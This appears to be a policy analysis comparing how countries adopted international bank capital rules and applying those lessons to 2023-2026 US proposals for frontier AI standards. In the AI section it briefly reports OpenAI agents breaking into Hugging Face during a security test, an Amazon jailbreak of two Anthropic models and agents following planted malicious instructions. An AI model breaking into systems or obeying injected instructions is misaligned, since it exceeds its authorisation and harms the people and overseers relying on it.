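A bank that needed $100 billion in capital would have needed $116 billion under the first plan and would need about $95 billion under the last. The last plan would cut the requirement by 7.8% for banks with less than $100 billion in assets. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), all the changes, including the leverage rule, would reduce required core capital across the banking system by $117 billion, a little under 6% of the more than $2 trillion that banks hold.

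Most of the reduction for the largest banks comes from the surcharge, which accounts for 3.8% by Barr's figures. This implies that the endgame rules alone would raise their requirements by a little over 1%. The proposal is stricter than Basel in one important way, because it would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk. It would also make banks with $100 billion or more start counting unrealised losses on many of their bonds, which Silicon Valley Bank did not have to do. Banks with less than $700 billion would get five years to adjust.

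Barr voted against all three proposals and counted more than 20 material departures from Basel that lowered requirements. In the most striking one, the United States, which had argued for the highest output floor in 2017, proposed to drop the floor for trading. Basel's trading rules use the standard method to limit how far a bank's models can reduce its requirement. The American proposal would instead make the standard method a ceiling, so a bank whose models produce a higher figure would not have to meet it. Barr warned that others would copy the change and start a "race to the bottom".

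Earlier in the same meeting, Bowman had defended the departures, arguing that supervisors should ask whether a rule suits American risks rather than whether it matches the international text. The ban on credit ratings made some differences unavoidable. Bowman would question whether the United States should take part if the Committee demanded "blind adherence". Federal Reserve staff said the package as a whole would still be stricter than the Basel standards.

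Barr and the staff also disagreed over how to treat short-term borrowing from investors, the kind of funding that investors had withdrawn from the conduits in 2007. The Federal Reserve had meant this borrowing to account for 20% of a bank's surcharge score, but it turned out to account for about 30%. The staff proposed to reduce its weight to the intended 20%, while Barr concluded that the problem was bigger than the Federal Reserve had thought. The staff noted that the borrowing had stayed at around 20% of the banks' total assets, and Barr noted that it had grown from about 30% to 40% of their risk-weighted assets. Both figures were correct because the banks had added safe assets with low risk weights. Safe assets make a run easier to survive, but Barr's measure shows that the borrowing had grown faster than the capital that risk-based capital ratios require.

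The Board approved the proposals for public comment by six votes to one, and comments closed on 18 June. It made the stress test changes final on 30 September (Federal Reserve (2026)). The endgame rules were still proposals on 6 December 2026. The Board had scheduled its vote on the final versions for 10 December, and the head of the FDIC had told Congress that the three agencies meant to finish by the end of the year (Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). The March text set no start date (Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*), although the Committee's own deadline was 1 January 2023.

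### How Europe, Britain and Japan responded

The EU put the rest of the package into force on 1 January 2025 but held back the trading-book rules, the successor to the 1996 market risk rule. It has delayed them twice, by a year each time, most recently to 1 January 2027. The first delay, in 2024, followed signs that the United States would miss its own July 2025 date. Banking Exchange's *EU Delays Key Part of Basel Reforms* reports that the EU's financial services commissioner, Mairead McGuinness, said the delay was needed to keep the rules fair for European banks.

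Because EU law allowed no third delay, the European Commission adopted an act in June 2026 that lets the rules start on time but cancels most of their effect until the end of 2029. If a bank's trading positions need 100 of capital under the old rules and 130 under the new ones, the bank may multiply the new figure by about 0.77, which brings it back to 100. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that banks can easily sell trading services across borders, and that delays and departures elsewhere, "particularly in the US", put European banks at risk. The act also copies several reliefs that other jurisdictions had introduced. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, a period they can extend to six.

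This resembles mock compliance, because European banks will calculate the new requirement without having to meet it. In this case, however, the Commission has published the arrangement and its end date, so investors need not be misled.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, announced in January 2025 that it would delay the standards by a year, to 1 January 2027. It cited competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would adopt them. Its final rules, *PS1/26* (2026), keep that date for most of the package but postpone the new rules on trading models until 2028. It has since proposed to let banks treat a test of those models as a monitoring exercise for three years instead of one, to bring Britain closer to other trading centres (Traders Union's *PRA consults on Basel 3.1 market risk model changes in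 UK*).

Japan went ahead and applied the full package, including the trading-book rules, to its large international banks by the end of March 2024, a year later than first planned. Switzerland followed in January 2025. Canada also moved early, but in 2025 it suspended the scheduled increases in its output floor because it could not tell what other countries would do.

The American delay only partly explains Europe's. Large European banks had also lobbied for a delay, and the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents them, welcomed the multiplier (AFME (2026)). The EU also had its derivatives exemption long before the endgame dispute. But the Commission could postpone the trading rules only to protect a level playing field, so it needed another jurisdiction's departure, in this case the American one, to justify its own.

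### Whether the standard still holds

The US departures may matter little, since banks hold more capital than regulators require. Fed staff expect American requirements to stay at least as strict as they were before the pandemic. No large jurisdiction has lowered Basel III's central 7% common equity requirement. In March 2026 about 75% of the Committee's member jurisdictions had implemented the last part of Basel III or were about to, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

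Banks' surplus capital offers less protection than it appears to. Banks keep a margin above whatever the requirement is, partly because falling into the regulatory buffer would limit their dividends, so a lower requirement usually leads to less capital over time. Investors expect this, and Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reported that the March proposals could free billions of dollars for lending, buybacks and dividends.

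Total capital is also the wrong comparison for trading, because a bank bidding for a contract compares the price with the capital that contract requires. If a bank in Paris and one in New York bid for the same derivative, the American bank can be better capitalised overall and still win the trade because its capital requirement for that contract is lower.

The other reading is that a standard has less influence on other countries when its main author follows it selectively. The trading rules are the best evidence for this. According to the BIS, by October 2025 the new credit risk rules were in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions, but the trading rules were in force in nearly 40%. Some of the gap exists because the trading rules are among the hardest to apply, but Europe and Britain also cited competition as a reason for delaying them. In May 2025 the Committee's oversight body, which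 includes the United States, Britain and the EU, unanimously reaffirmed that it expected members to implement the package. One month later the European Commission postponed the trading rules for the second time.

The evidence supports each reading for a different part of the rules. Countries have kept the ratios that investors can see and compare, even while the United States was years late with the endgame, but they have weakened or delayed the rules for business their banks could lose to foreign competitors. The European multiplier will test how lasting that damage is. If an American trading rule is in force by the end of 2029 and the EU still extends its relief, the American delay will look more like an excuse for that relief than its cause.

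## What made other countries adopt: the explanations compared

European governments kept the Basel III ratios that investors compare and delayed the trading rules that would have taken business from their banks. In 2001, Simmons proposed a theory of when countries copy a foreign rule and when they resist it. Her theory explains these choices fairly well, and several later writers developed their own explanations by disputing hers.

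### Simmons's two questions

Simmons assumes that regulators in the dominant financial centre change a rule for domestic reasons and keep the change even if others refuse to follow. She then asks whether other countries, or their firms, gain by copying the rule, and how much their refusal harms the dominant centre.

A new rule can give others a reason to do the opposite. Economic sanctions, for example, raise the profits of anyone still willing to trade with the target country. If American officials refuse to approve a medicine that Mexican officials consider safe, Mexico has an extra reason to sell it.

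The amount of harm determines how much pressure the dominant centre applies, and Simmons reasons that the centre should be willing to spend up to the cost of that harm. If the harm comes from a few known places, the centre can bargain with or threaten each one. If the business can easily move, a deal with one country only sends it to another, so the centre needs an international body to monitor many countries at once and coordinate punishments. Simmons treats international bodies as tools of the dominant centre, and thinks other countries might have preferred that the centre had never changed its rule.

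The answers combine into four cases, each of which she illustrates with a field of finance.

| | Refusal does the dominant centre much harm | Refusal does it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Others gain by copying | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an international body explains it and trains supervisors | Accounting for share listings: markets spread the rule company by company, and an international body at most makes it look multilateral |
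| Others gain by refusing | Money laundering: the centre applies political pressure through a body that inspects and punishes | Information sharing between securities regulators: little harmonisation, and no reason to build a strong body |

The theory explains why the Basel Committee of the 1990s ran training courses while FATF sent reviewers and threatened expulsion, although many of the same governments belonged to both. It also explains why there was no race to the bottom in capital rules, since the dominant financial centre does not need to lower its standards even if smaller centres undercut each other.

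Simmons concedes that information sharing fits her theory worst. She suggests that it was moving towards the left-hand column after Barings collapsed, because a refusal to share trading data could now hide dangers to the whole system. This is reasonable, but a theory is hard to test if a case can be reclassified after the event.

Simmons also admits that nobody can predict how much harm a refusal will do, for example how much it would harm the United States if other countries ignored the Basel rules. A researcher might then infer the harm from how hard Washington pushed, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

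Later events did not fit the right-hand column of the table well. In 2001 Simmons described IOSCO as passive, with a "ridiculously broad" membership. A year later it adopted a memorandum with a demanding entry test, and it eventually penalised members that had not signed. In accounting, companies did want a common standard, as she predicted, but most of the world settled on one that was not American. Her theory allows for only one dominant centre.

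### Drezner: agreement between the great powers

The political scientist Daniel Drezner's *All politics is global* (2007) defines great powers by the size of their markets, which at the time meant the United States and the European Union. An essay about the book in Cato Unbound (2007) calls agreement between the great powers "necessary and sufficient" for effective global governance of any issue. If they agree, they write the rule in a small club and press it on everyone else, which is how the book classifies finance. If they disagree, each recruits other countries to its own rival standard, which is how the book classifies genetically modified crops.

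Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, summarises how Drezner applies this to the years after the Asian crisis. Politicians in poorer countries resisted new financial standards because control of the banks let them reward supporters, and offshore centres resisted because lax rules brought them business. The great powers therefore gave the drafting to bodies they controlled, then enforced the result through IMF loan conditions, sanctions and public shaming.

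Accounting standards fit Drezner's explanation much better than Simmons's, because the SEC gave way only after the EU, a second large market, had backed international standards. The failed talks on capital rules for securities firms also fit Drezner's explanation, since the United States and Europe wanted different rules and did not agree on common ones.

Calling great-power agreement sufficient is an overstatement, though. The United States and the EU both endorsed the last part of Basel III in 2017, then both delayed its trading rules. The great powers also agreed on what Asian banks should do after 1997, and often got compliance only on paper. Their agreement seems to be enough to get a rule written and announced, but not to get it enforced. Verdier adds that Drezner treats finance as a single field. This leaves unexplained why supervisors wrote a detailed capital rule for banks in 1988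 but had no common framework for insurers' solvency until 2007, and then a much looser one.

The list of great powers is also out of date. A 2007 reply from Singapore in Cato Unbound argued that China and India would have to help make global rules. Both joined the Basel Committee in 2009, and Jones now names Beijing alongside Washington and London among the capitals whose regulators shape decisions in poorer countries.

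### Bach and Newman: a market needs a regulator

A foreign company that considers ignoring a rule cares how likely a penalty is as well as how large. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, argue that market size affects only how large the penalty could be. The likelihood depends on regulatory capacity, which they define as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules at home. It has three parts:

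- expertise, meaning trained staff, money and experience
- coherence, meaning that one body is clearly in charge
- legal power to punish, above all by keeping firms out of the market.

Bach and Newman multiply a regulator's expertise, coherence and legal power instead of adding them, so a regulator that lacks any one of them has no capacity. Suppose one regulator scores 0.9 for expertise, 0.9 for coherence and 0.2 for legal power, while another scores 0.6 on each. The first has the higher sum (2.0 against 1.8), but the second has the higher product (0.22 against 0.16) and so has more influence abroad.

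Their evidence comes from securities markets. In the early 1980s, American stock markets were worth almost five times as much as those of the five largest European countries they counted. By 1991 the ratio was below two. If market size decided influence, the SEC should have been losing influence, but it was spreading its rules. Swiss bank secrecy had obstructed its two largest insider trading cases, so the SEC publicly considered shutting out traders who would not waive such protection. It then offered foreign regulators cooperation agreements. Only 11 of 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading in 1980, but 83 of 97 did by 1998.

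European influence grew later, when the ratio had settled at around two and a half but regulation in Europe had changed. EU law had made every member state create an independent securities regulator, and these regulators had begun to act together. In 2002 the EU required any financial conglomerate active in Europe to have one supervisor for the whole group. American supervision did not meet this requirement, and American regulators had to revise their rules because large American firms wanted to stay in Europe.

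Bach and Newman's second field is data privacy. A 1995 EU directive restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The United States led in online business, with 31,000 secure web servers in 1999 to Europe's 9,000, but it had no privacy regulator. Nearly thirty countries, including Canada and Japan, adopted European-style laws. The United States prevailed mainly in the dispute over airline passenger records, because its customs officials could refuse landing rights and threatened fines of $6,000 per passenger. Even there, the EU limited which details the airlines handed over.

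Their argument explains why the Kerry Amendment failed in banking better than Simmons's does. The United States had the market and a severe penalty, but the department in charge opposed the law. The audit law of 2020 avoided this problem by having a specialised inspector make the decision and requiring the SEC to act on it.

Bach and Newman acknowledge that two fields cannot settle the matter, and they would like a numerical index of capacity. Bach and Newman (2007) extend the claim to a broad range of sectors, still without such an index. Without one, researchers risk judging a regulator capable because it won. The server figures are also a weak measure of market size, because a company deciding whether to obey a European privacy law cares about its customers in Europe, not whether America has more servers. Europe's market may have been large enough to explain its influence.

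### Bradford: rules that spread through companies

A foreign rule can spread without any government agreeing to it or threatening anybody. Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012), a law article she expanded into a book in 2020, explains how EU rules spread this way. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* contrasts this route with political agreement and with coercion through sanctions.

Bradford gives five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, capable regulators and the political will for strict rules. The business it regulates must be unable to move away, and companies must find it cheaper or easier to follow one rule everywhere than to run separate versions.

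Suppose a manufacturer sells 10 million appliances a year, 3 million of them in Europe, and a European safety rule adds €2 to the cost of each appliance. Following the rule everywhere costs €20 million a year. Following it only in Europe costs €6 million plus the cost of a second production line. If that line costs more than €14 million a year, the manufacturer makes every appliance to the European rule, and buyers in Brazil get the European version even though no Brazilian law requires it.

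In Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford credits the EU's influence to more than 500 million fairly wealthy consumers, strong regulators and support for protective rules on both left and right. Because money can move more easily than consumers, banking usually fails the fourth condition, and often the fifth as well, as the American banks' London swaps showed. Supervisors partly addressed this by applying the Basel Accord to whole banking groups.

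Bradford's reasoning applies best to accounting. Large companies spend a lot preparing their accounts and do not want to do it twice, which helps explain why Veba adopted American standards outright when the SEC asked only for a reconciliation.

### Verdier: what networks of regulators cannot do

Bodies like the Basel Committee and IOSCO are networks of officials rather than organisations of states. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that such networks could govern effectively without a world government. Verdier, also a lawyer, disagreed, and summarised the case in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). Regulators answer to legislatures and interest groups at home, and a bank supervisor has no authority to offer another country a concession on trade or defence in return for higher capital requirements. So when a rule would create winners and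 losers, the network waters it down or the strongest members impose their version. Once a rule exists, the network cannot stop members from loosening it.

*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) disputes this, counting bank capital and accounting standards among the achievements of regulatory networks. Verdier's 2013 article also grants several successes and tries to explain which ones were possible. It identifies three groups that can each block a standard in practice: national regulators, large financial firms and the governments of the great powers. A standard succeeds if one group strongly supports it and the others at least tolerate it.

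Cooperation against fraud meets this test easily. Regulators gain powers, large firms can hardly lobby against it, and the American government uses it heavily. In its 2010 fiscal year the SEC sent foreign regulators 605 requests for help and responded to 457 from them. Capital rules are harder because they cost banks money and divide governments. During the Basel II talks, the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder refused support unless the rules went easier on loans to small and medium-sized firms. When an international bank fails, each country tends to seize the assets within its reach for its own creditors, and nobody has solved this problem.

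Verdier allows one exception. After a financial crisis, public anger can push through a capital rule that banks oppose, but the rule tends to weaken as the crisis recedes. This fairly describes the years from 1988 to 2007. Few claims in this literature have been tested against later events, but this one has held up well, as US agencies replaced their 2023 plan for higher requirements with a 2026 plan for lower ones. But the central 7% requirement has survived so far, so there are limits to this weakening that Verdier's argument does not specify.

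The idea of a practical veto is less useful for explaining past successes, because if a standard passed, almost by definition nobody powerful blocked it.

Verdier also objects to Simmons's reliance on market pressure. Investors struggle to spot mock compliance, and if a rule lowers banks' profits to protect everyone else, shareholders may even prefer the banks that avoid it.

### The four outcomes

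Simmons's theory works best for countries that copied willingly. More than a hundred governments adopted the 1988 ratio, mostly without anyone threatening them, and European companies adopted American accounting standards to attract investors. But Ho's statistics and Jones's interviews both point to domestic political motives that she left out.

Countries also adopted the Accord under pressure at an earlier stage, when the threat implied by the US-UK deal brought in the large ones. Markets then brought in most of the rest. Simmons's table doesn't show this sequence because it lists one mechanism per field. Drezner's account fits the money laundering campaign, which began to work once the Group of Seven took it over. Bach and Newman's account helps explain why Chinese officials gave way in 2022 to a threat from a capable agency, when the Kerry Amendment had achieved little.

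Walter's and Verdier's explanations work best for adoption that exists only on paper, as in Indonesia after 1997 and later in Angola, because both consider who stands to lose at home. This mock compliance differs from what Drezner calls "sham standards", which Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) describes as rules too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect. The Basel ratio was precise, but supervisors valued the loans loosely.

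The failed 1992 talks are of limited use for choosing between the theories, because all three predict failure and all three may be right. Drezner would blame the split between the United States and Europe, Bach and Newman the weakness of European regulators, and Singer the SEC's lack of need for foreign help.

### Conditions that recur

Six conditions come up repeatedly in these cases. The table compares them across five attempts by American or British regulators to change rules abroad. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

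| Condition | Basel Accord, 1988 | Kerry Amendment, 1988 | Capital for securities firms, 1992 | FATF, from 1989 | Chinese audits, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market others could not forgo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple, measurable rule | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Capable supervisor at home | Yes | No, the Treasury objected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second major centre on side | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
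| Believable threat to access | Implied | No | No | Yes, through foreign banks | Yes |
| Forum with a voice for others | For members | No | Yes | For members | No |
| Result | Agreed, then widely copied | Very little | No rule | Wide compliance, often slow | Inspectors got access |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. The cases are also not independent, because the US government turned to a multilateral body after the Kerry Amendment failed. Still, the evidence is better for some conditions than for others.

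A large market was present in every case, including the failures, so it cannot be enough by itself. The best evidence that it is necessary is that FATF failed with Iran and North Korea, which were already largely cut off from the US market. Two such unusual countries are weak evidence, but the logic is hard to dispute.

The evidence that simple rules spread more easily covers more countries than the evidence for any other explanation. The 1988 capital ratio spread much faster than its more complex successors, though the newer rules also demanded better capital, so cost may explain some of the difference. A single published figure is easy to compare, but banks can also easily inflate it, as Japanese and Korean banks did.

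I think the evidence for the third condition, a capable supervisor, is moderate. It comes mainly from the two fields Bach and Newman studied and from the contrast between the Kerry Amendment and the audit law. Countries that copy a rule also need capable supervisors, and much of the adoption that was only on paper happened where supervisors lacked staff or political backing.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison suggests that the support of a second major financial centre helps win adoption. The United States tried to change money laundering rules alone in 1988 and with the Group of Seven from 1989, with the same market power both times. The joint attempt did far better, but it also introduced peer review and a less drastic penalty, which may explain part of its success. Britain likewise had more success seeking a common capital rule with the United States in 1987 than against it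 in 1992. The Chinese audit case is the exception, because Congress was regulating companies that had chosen to list in New York and could remove them without London's help.

Threats to cut off access worked when they were limited enough to carry out. China's change of course after the 2020 law and the run on ABLV are both good evidence of this. They show that a threat can produce quick compliance with a specific demand, but they are much weaker evidence that it can make a foreign government supervise well for years.

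The evidence that a forum leads countries to adopt is the most mixed. Japan signed the Accord after winning its 45% concession, and European governments preferred accounting standards they had some influence over. Yet the securities regulators had a forum in 1992 and still failed, and about a hundred countries adopted the Accord without a seat on the Committee. A say in the rules seems to matter most to countries large enough to refuse them. Giving countries a say also has a drawback, because the concessions to Japan and France made the Accord's ratio harder to compare across countries.

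## 2023 to 2026: the proposals for a US-led frontier AI standard

In most of the financial cases, the United States had a supervisor with legal powers before it tried to change rules abroad. It has no such supervisor for frontier AI, only a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, an executive order that invites companies to show the government their models before release, and several proposals for something larger. Most of those proposals come from the companies that build the models.

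### CAISI and the network of institutes

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. That October President Joe Biden ordered developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations, along with the results of its safety tests.

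Britain held the first international summit on frontier AI in November 2023, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on technical standards. The institute could not compel a company to hand over a model, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release.

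In November 2024 the United States, eight other governments and the EU began linking AI safety institutes in a network that runs joint tests and compares methods. The network does not write rules.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. In June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and helping keep the United States dominant in international AI standards. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that the United States should lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, export American AI to its allies and counter Chinese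 influence in international bodies.

CAISI mostly tests models and publishes methods. In September 2025, for example, it reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on the most secure of these models were on average twelve times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

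The centre had a difficult 2026. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its partners continued to publish. In October the data company Scale AI released a benchmark called DualChem, meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre. (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) spells the centre's initials with a second S.)

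### The executive order of June 2026

In late May 2026, the White House abruptly postponed signing an order on frontier models, after inviting AI executives to watch. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the order that Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the May draft. One difference, very important to the companies, was how long the government could have a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

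The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a three-step process. First, agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, a developer may let the government examine such a model and help choose which trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get it early. For example, the developer could give the model to the government on 1 September and to those partners on 1 October.

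All of this is voluntary for the companies, and the order states that nothing in the section creates a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the War Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security. They must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. This division of work followed months of infighting, including what *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) calls a three-way turf battle.

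### The shutdown of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the fullest account.

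Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get past the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury secretary, and Lutnick's letter followed within about 24 hours. Anthropic complained that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". It remains unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the findings.

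The letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but an online service does not normally know its users' nationality, and many American companies that use the models employ foreigners. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days.

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the "deemed export" rules, which treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rules cover showing a foreign engineer the design of a controlled machine, but it is much less clear that they cover someone typing a question into a model on an American server. An analysis published by the Harvard Law Review, which Rasser cites, points out that in this case the software never leaves the country. The government's counterargument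 is that a user abroad can still get the model's capabilities without getting its code.

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded any authority Congress had given the department. Anthropic's service resumed a week later, but this did not settle the legal question.

In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, and some observers would call the June letter retaliation. Rasser argues that, whatever the motive, even a sound technical case needed a proper procedure for checking the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create a security review agency for AI, with a path towards mutual recognition among allies.

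### The unpublished framework

By early July the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models. Stan, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that these would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could access advanced models in the United States and abroad. The access rules would address the question Lutnick's letter raised three weeks earlier.

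On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The White House did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from developers who could not see the terms. The text was still secret five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so foreign governments could not read it either.

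### OpenAI's proposals for an international standard

In June, OpenAI had argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the United States was particularly well placed to shape global governance. It cited things no company can supply: classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and cyber defence, secure computing sites and working relations with other governments.

On 1 July, the day after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a "US-led international forum" in the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives, technical experts and others to agree on standards and assess risks. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". A country that refused the standards could therefore lose access to the models, which would resemble the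 market access conditions used in finance. Altman named international financial standards and aviation safety rules as precedents.

OpenAI's more detailed proposal, published on 21 September, has no such condition. It focuses on recursive self-improvement, the company's term for AI systems that take over more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. It warned that humans might otherwise lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understood.

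Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes how the plan would work. The United States would lead, through CAISI and national industry bodies, and would build on the institutes that Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea have set up. Capability benchmarks would determine which models counted as frontier models. The standards could cover three subjects:

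- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a company AI systems carry out on their own
- how humans should oversee automated research, and which processes should trigger an immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with severity levels that all countries share.

A standard on the first subject might, for instance, specify how every company should calculate the share of its experiments that AI systems designed and ran without human approval. Governments could then compare companies, much as investors compare banks' capital ratios.

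OpenAI stressed that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether and how to write them into its own law, so the proposal is for soft law. The company cited financial stability and aviation as fields where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. It also wrote that the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that developers of open models, which anyone can download, should have a say.

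OpenAI's domestic programme goes further. *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Until Congress acts, the company supports state legislation, including California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. It also promises to work with other developers on common standards "with or without government support".

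### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected most of its funding to come from the industry, so that it could afford expert staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, but its authority rests on public law. Almost every American broker that deals with the public must join, the SEC must approve FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel its members.

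OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had first wanted one with federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but that this plan stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new regulation. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

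The three companies hoped to launch their own body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). That report relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan, so the details are less certain than the project's existence. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify independent auditors.

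As of September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. No one had defined the threshold above which a model would count as frontier. Meta and many developers of open models were expected to fall outside the first round, but could come under the standards if their models crossed that threshold. The companies had also not set out any enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

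Competitors objected before the plan was complete. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but disputed who should write them and whose interests they should protect.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

At the end of September Trump met the heads of the main companies at the White House. Public concern about AI had risen sharply, partly because a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models and code, during a security test. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition had helped stall the public-private regulator, both signed.

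According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also promised to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. They accepted outside evaluation, and an independent board committee is to review reports on how well the controls work.

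The White House announced no way of enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which comes from outside the industry, is the one American plan that would use supervisors' most direct tool, placing examiners inside the companies, as at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. It would also have federal agencies and national laboratories publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with the safeguards it requires, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

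| Plan | Who would write the standards | Why companies would follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum, July | Governments, technical experts and others | Access to the technology |
| OpenAI's proposal, September | CAISI, other national institutes and industry bodies | National law, where a government chooses |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body set up by three companies | Not yet decided |
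| Joint Commitment | The White House and six companies | Reputation |
| Hazard levels | Federal agencies | Resident examiners and penalties |

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has binding rules for frontier models. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and the duties it places on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The European rule therefore covers some models that Biden's reporting rule would not have, such as one trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations.

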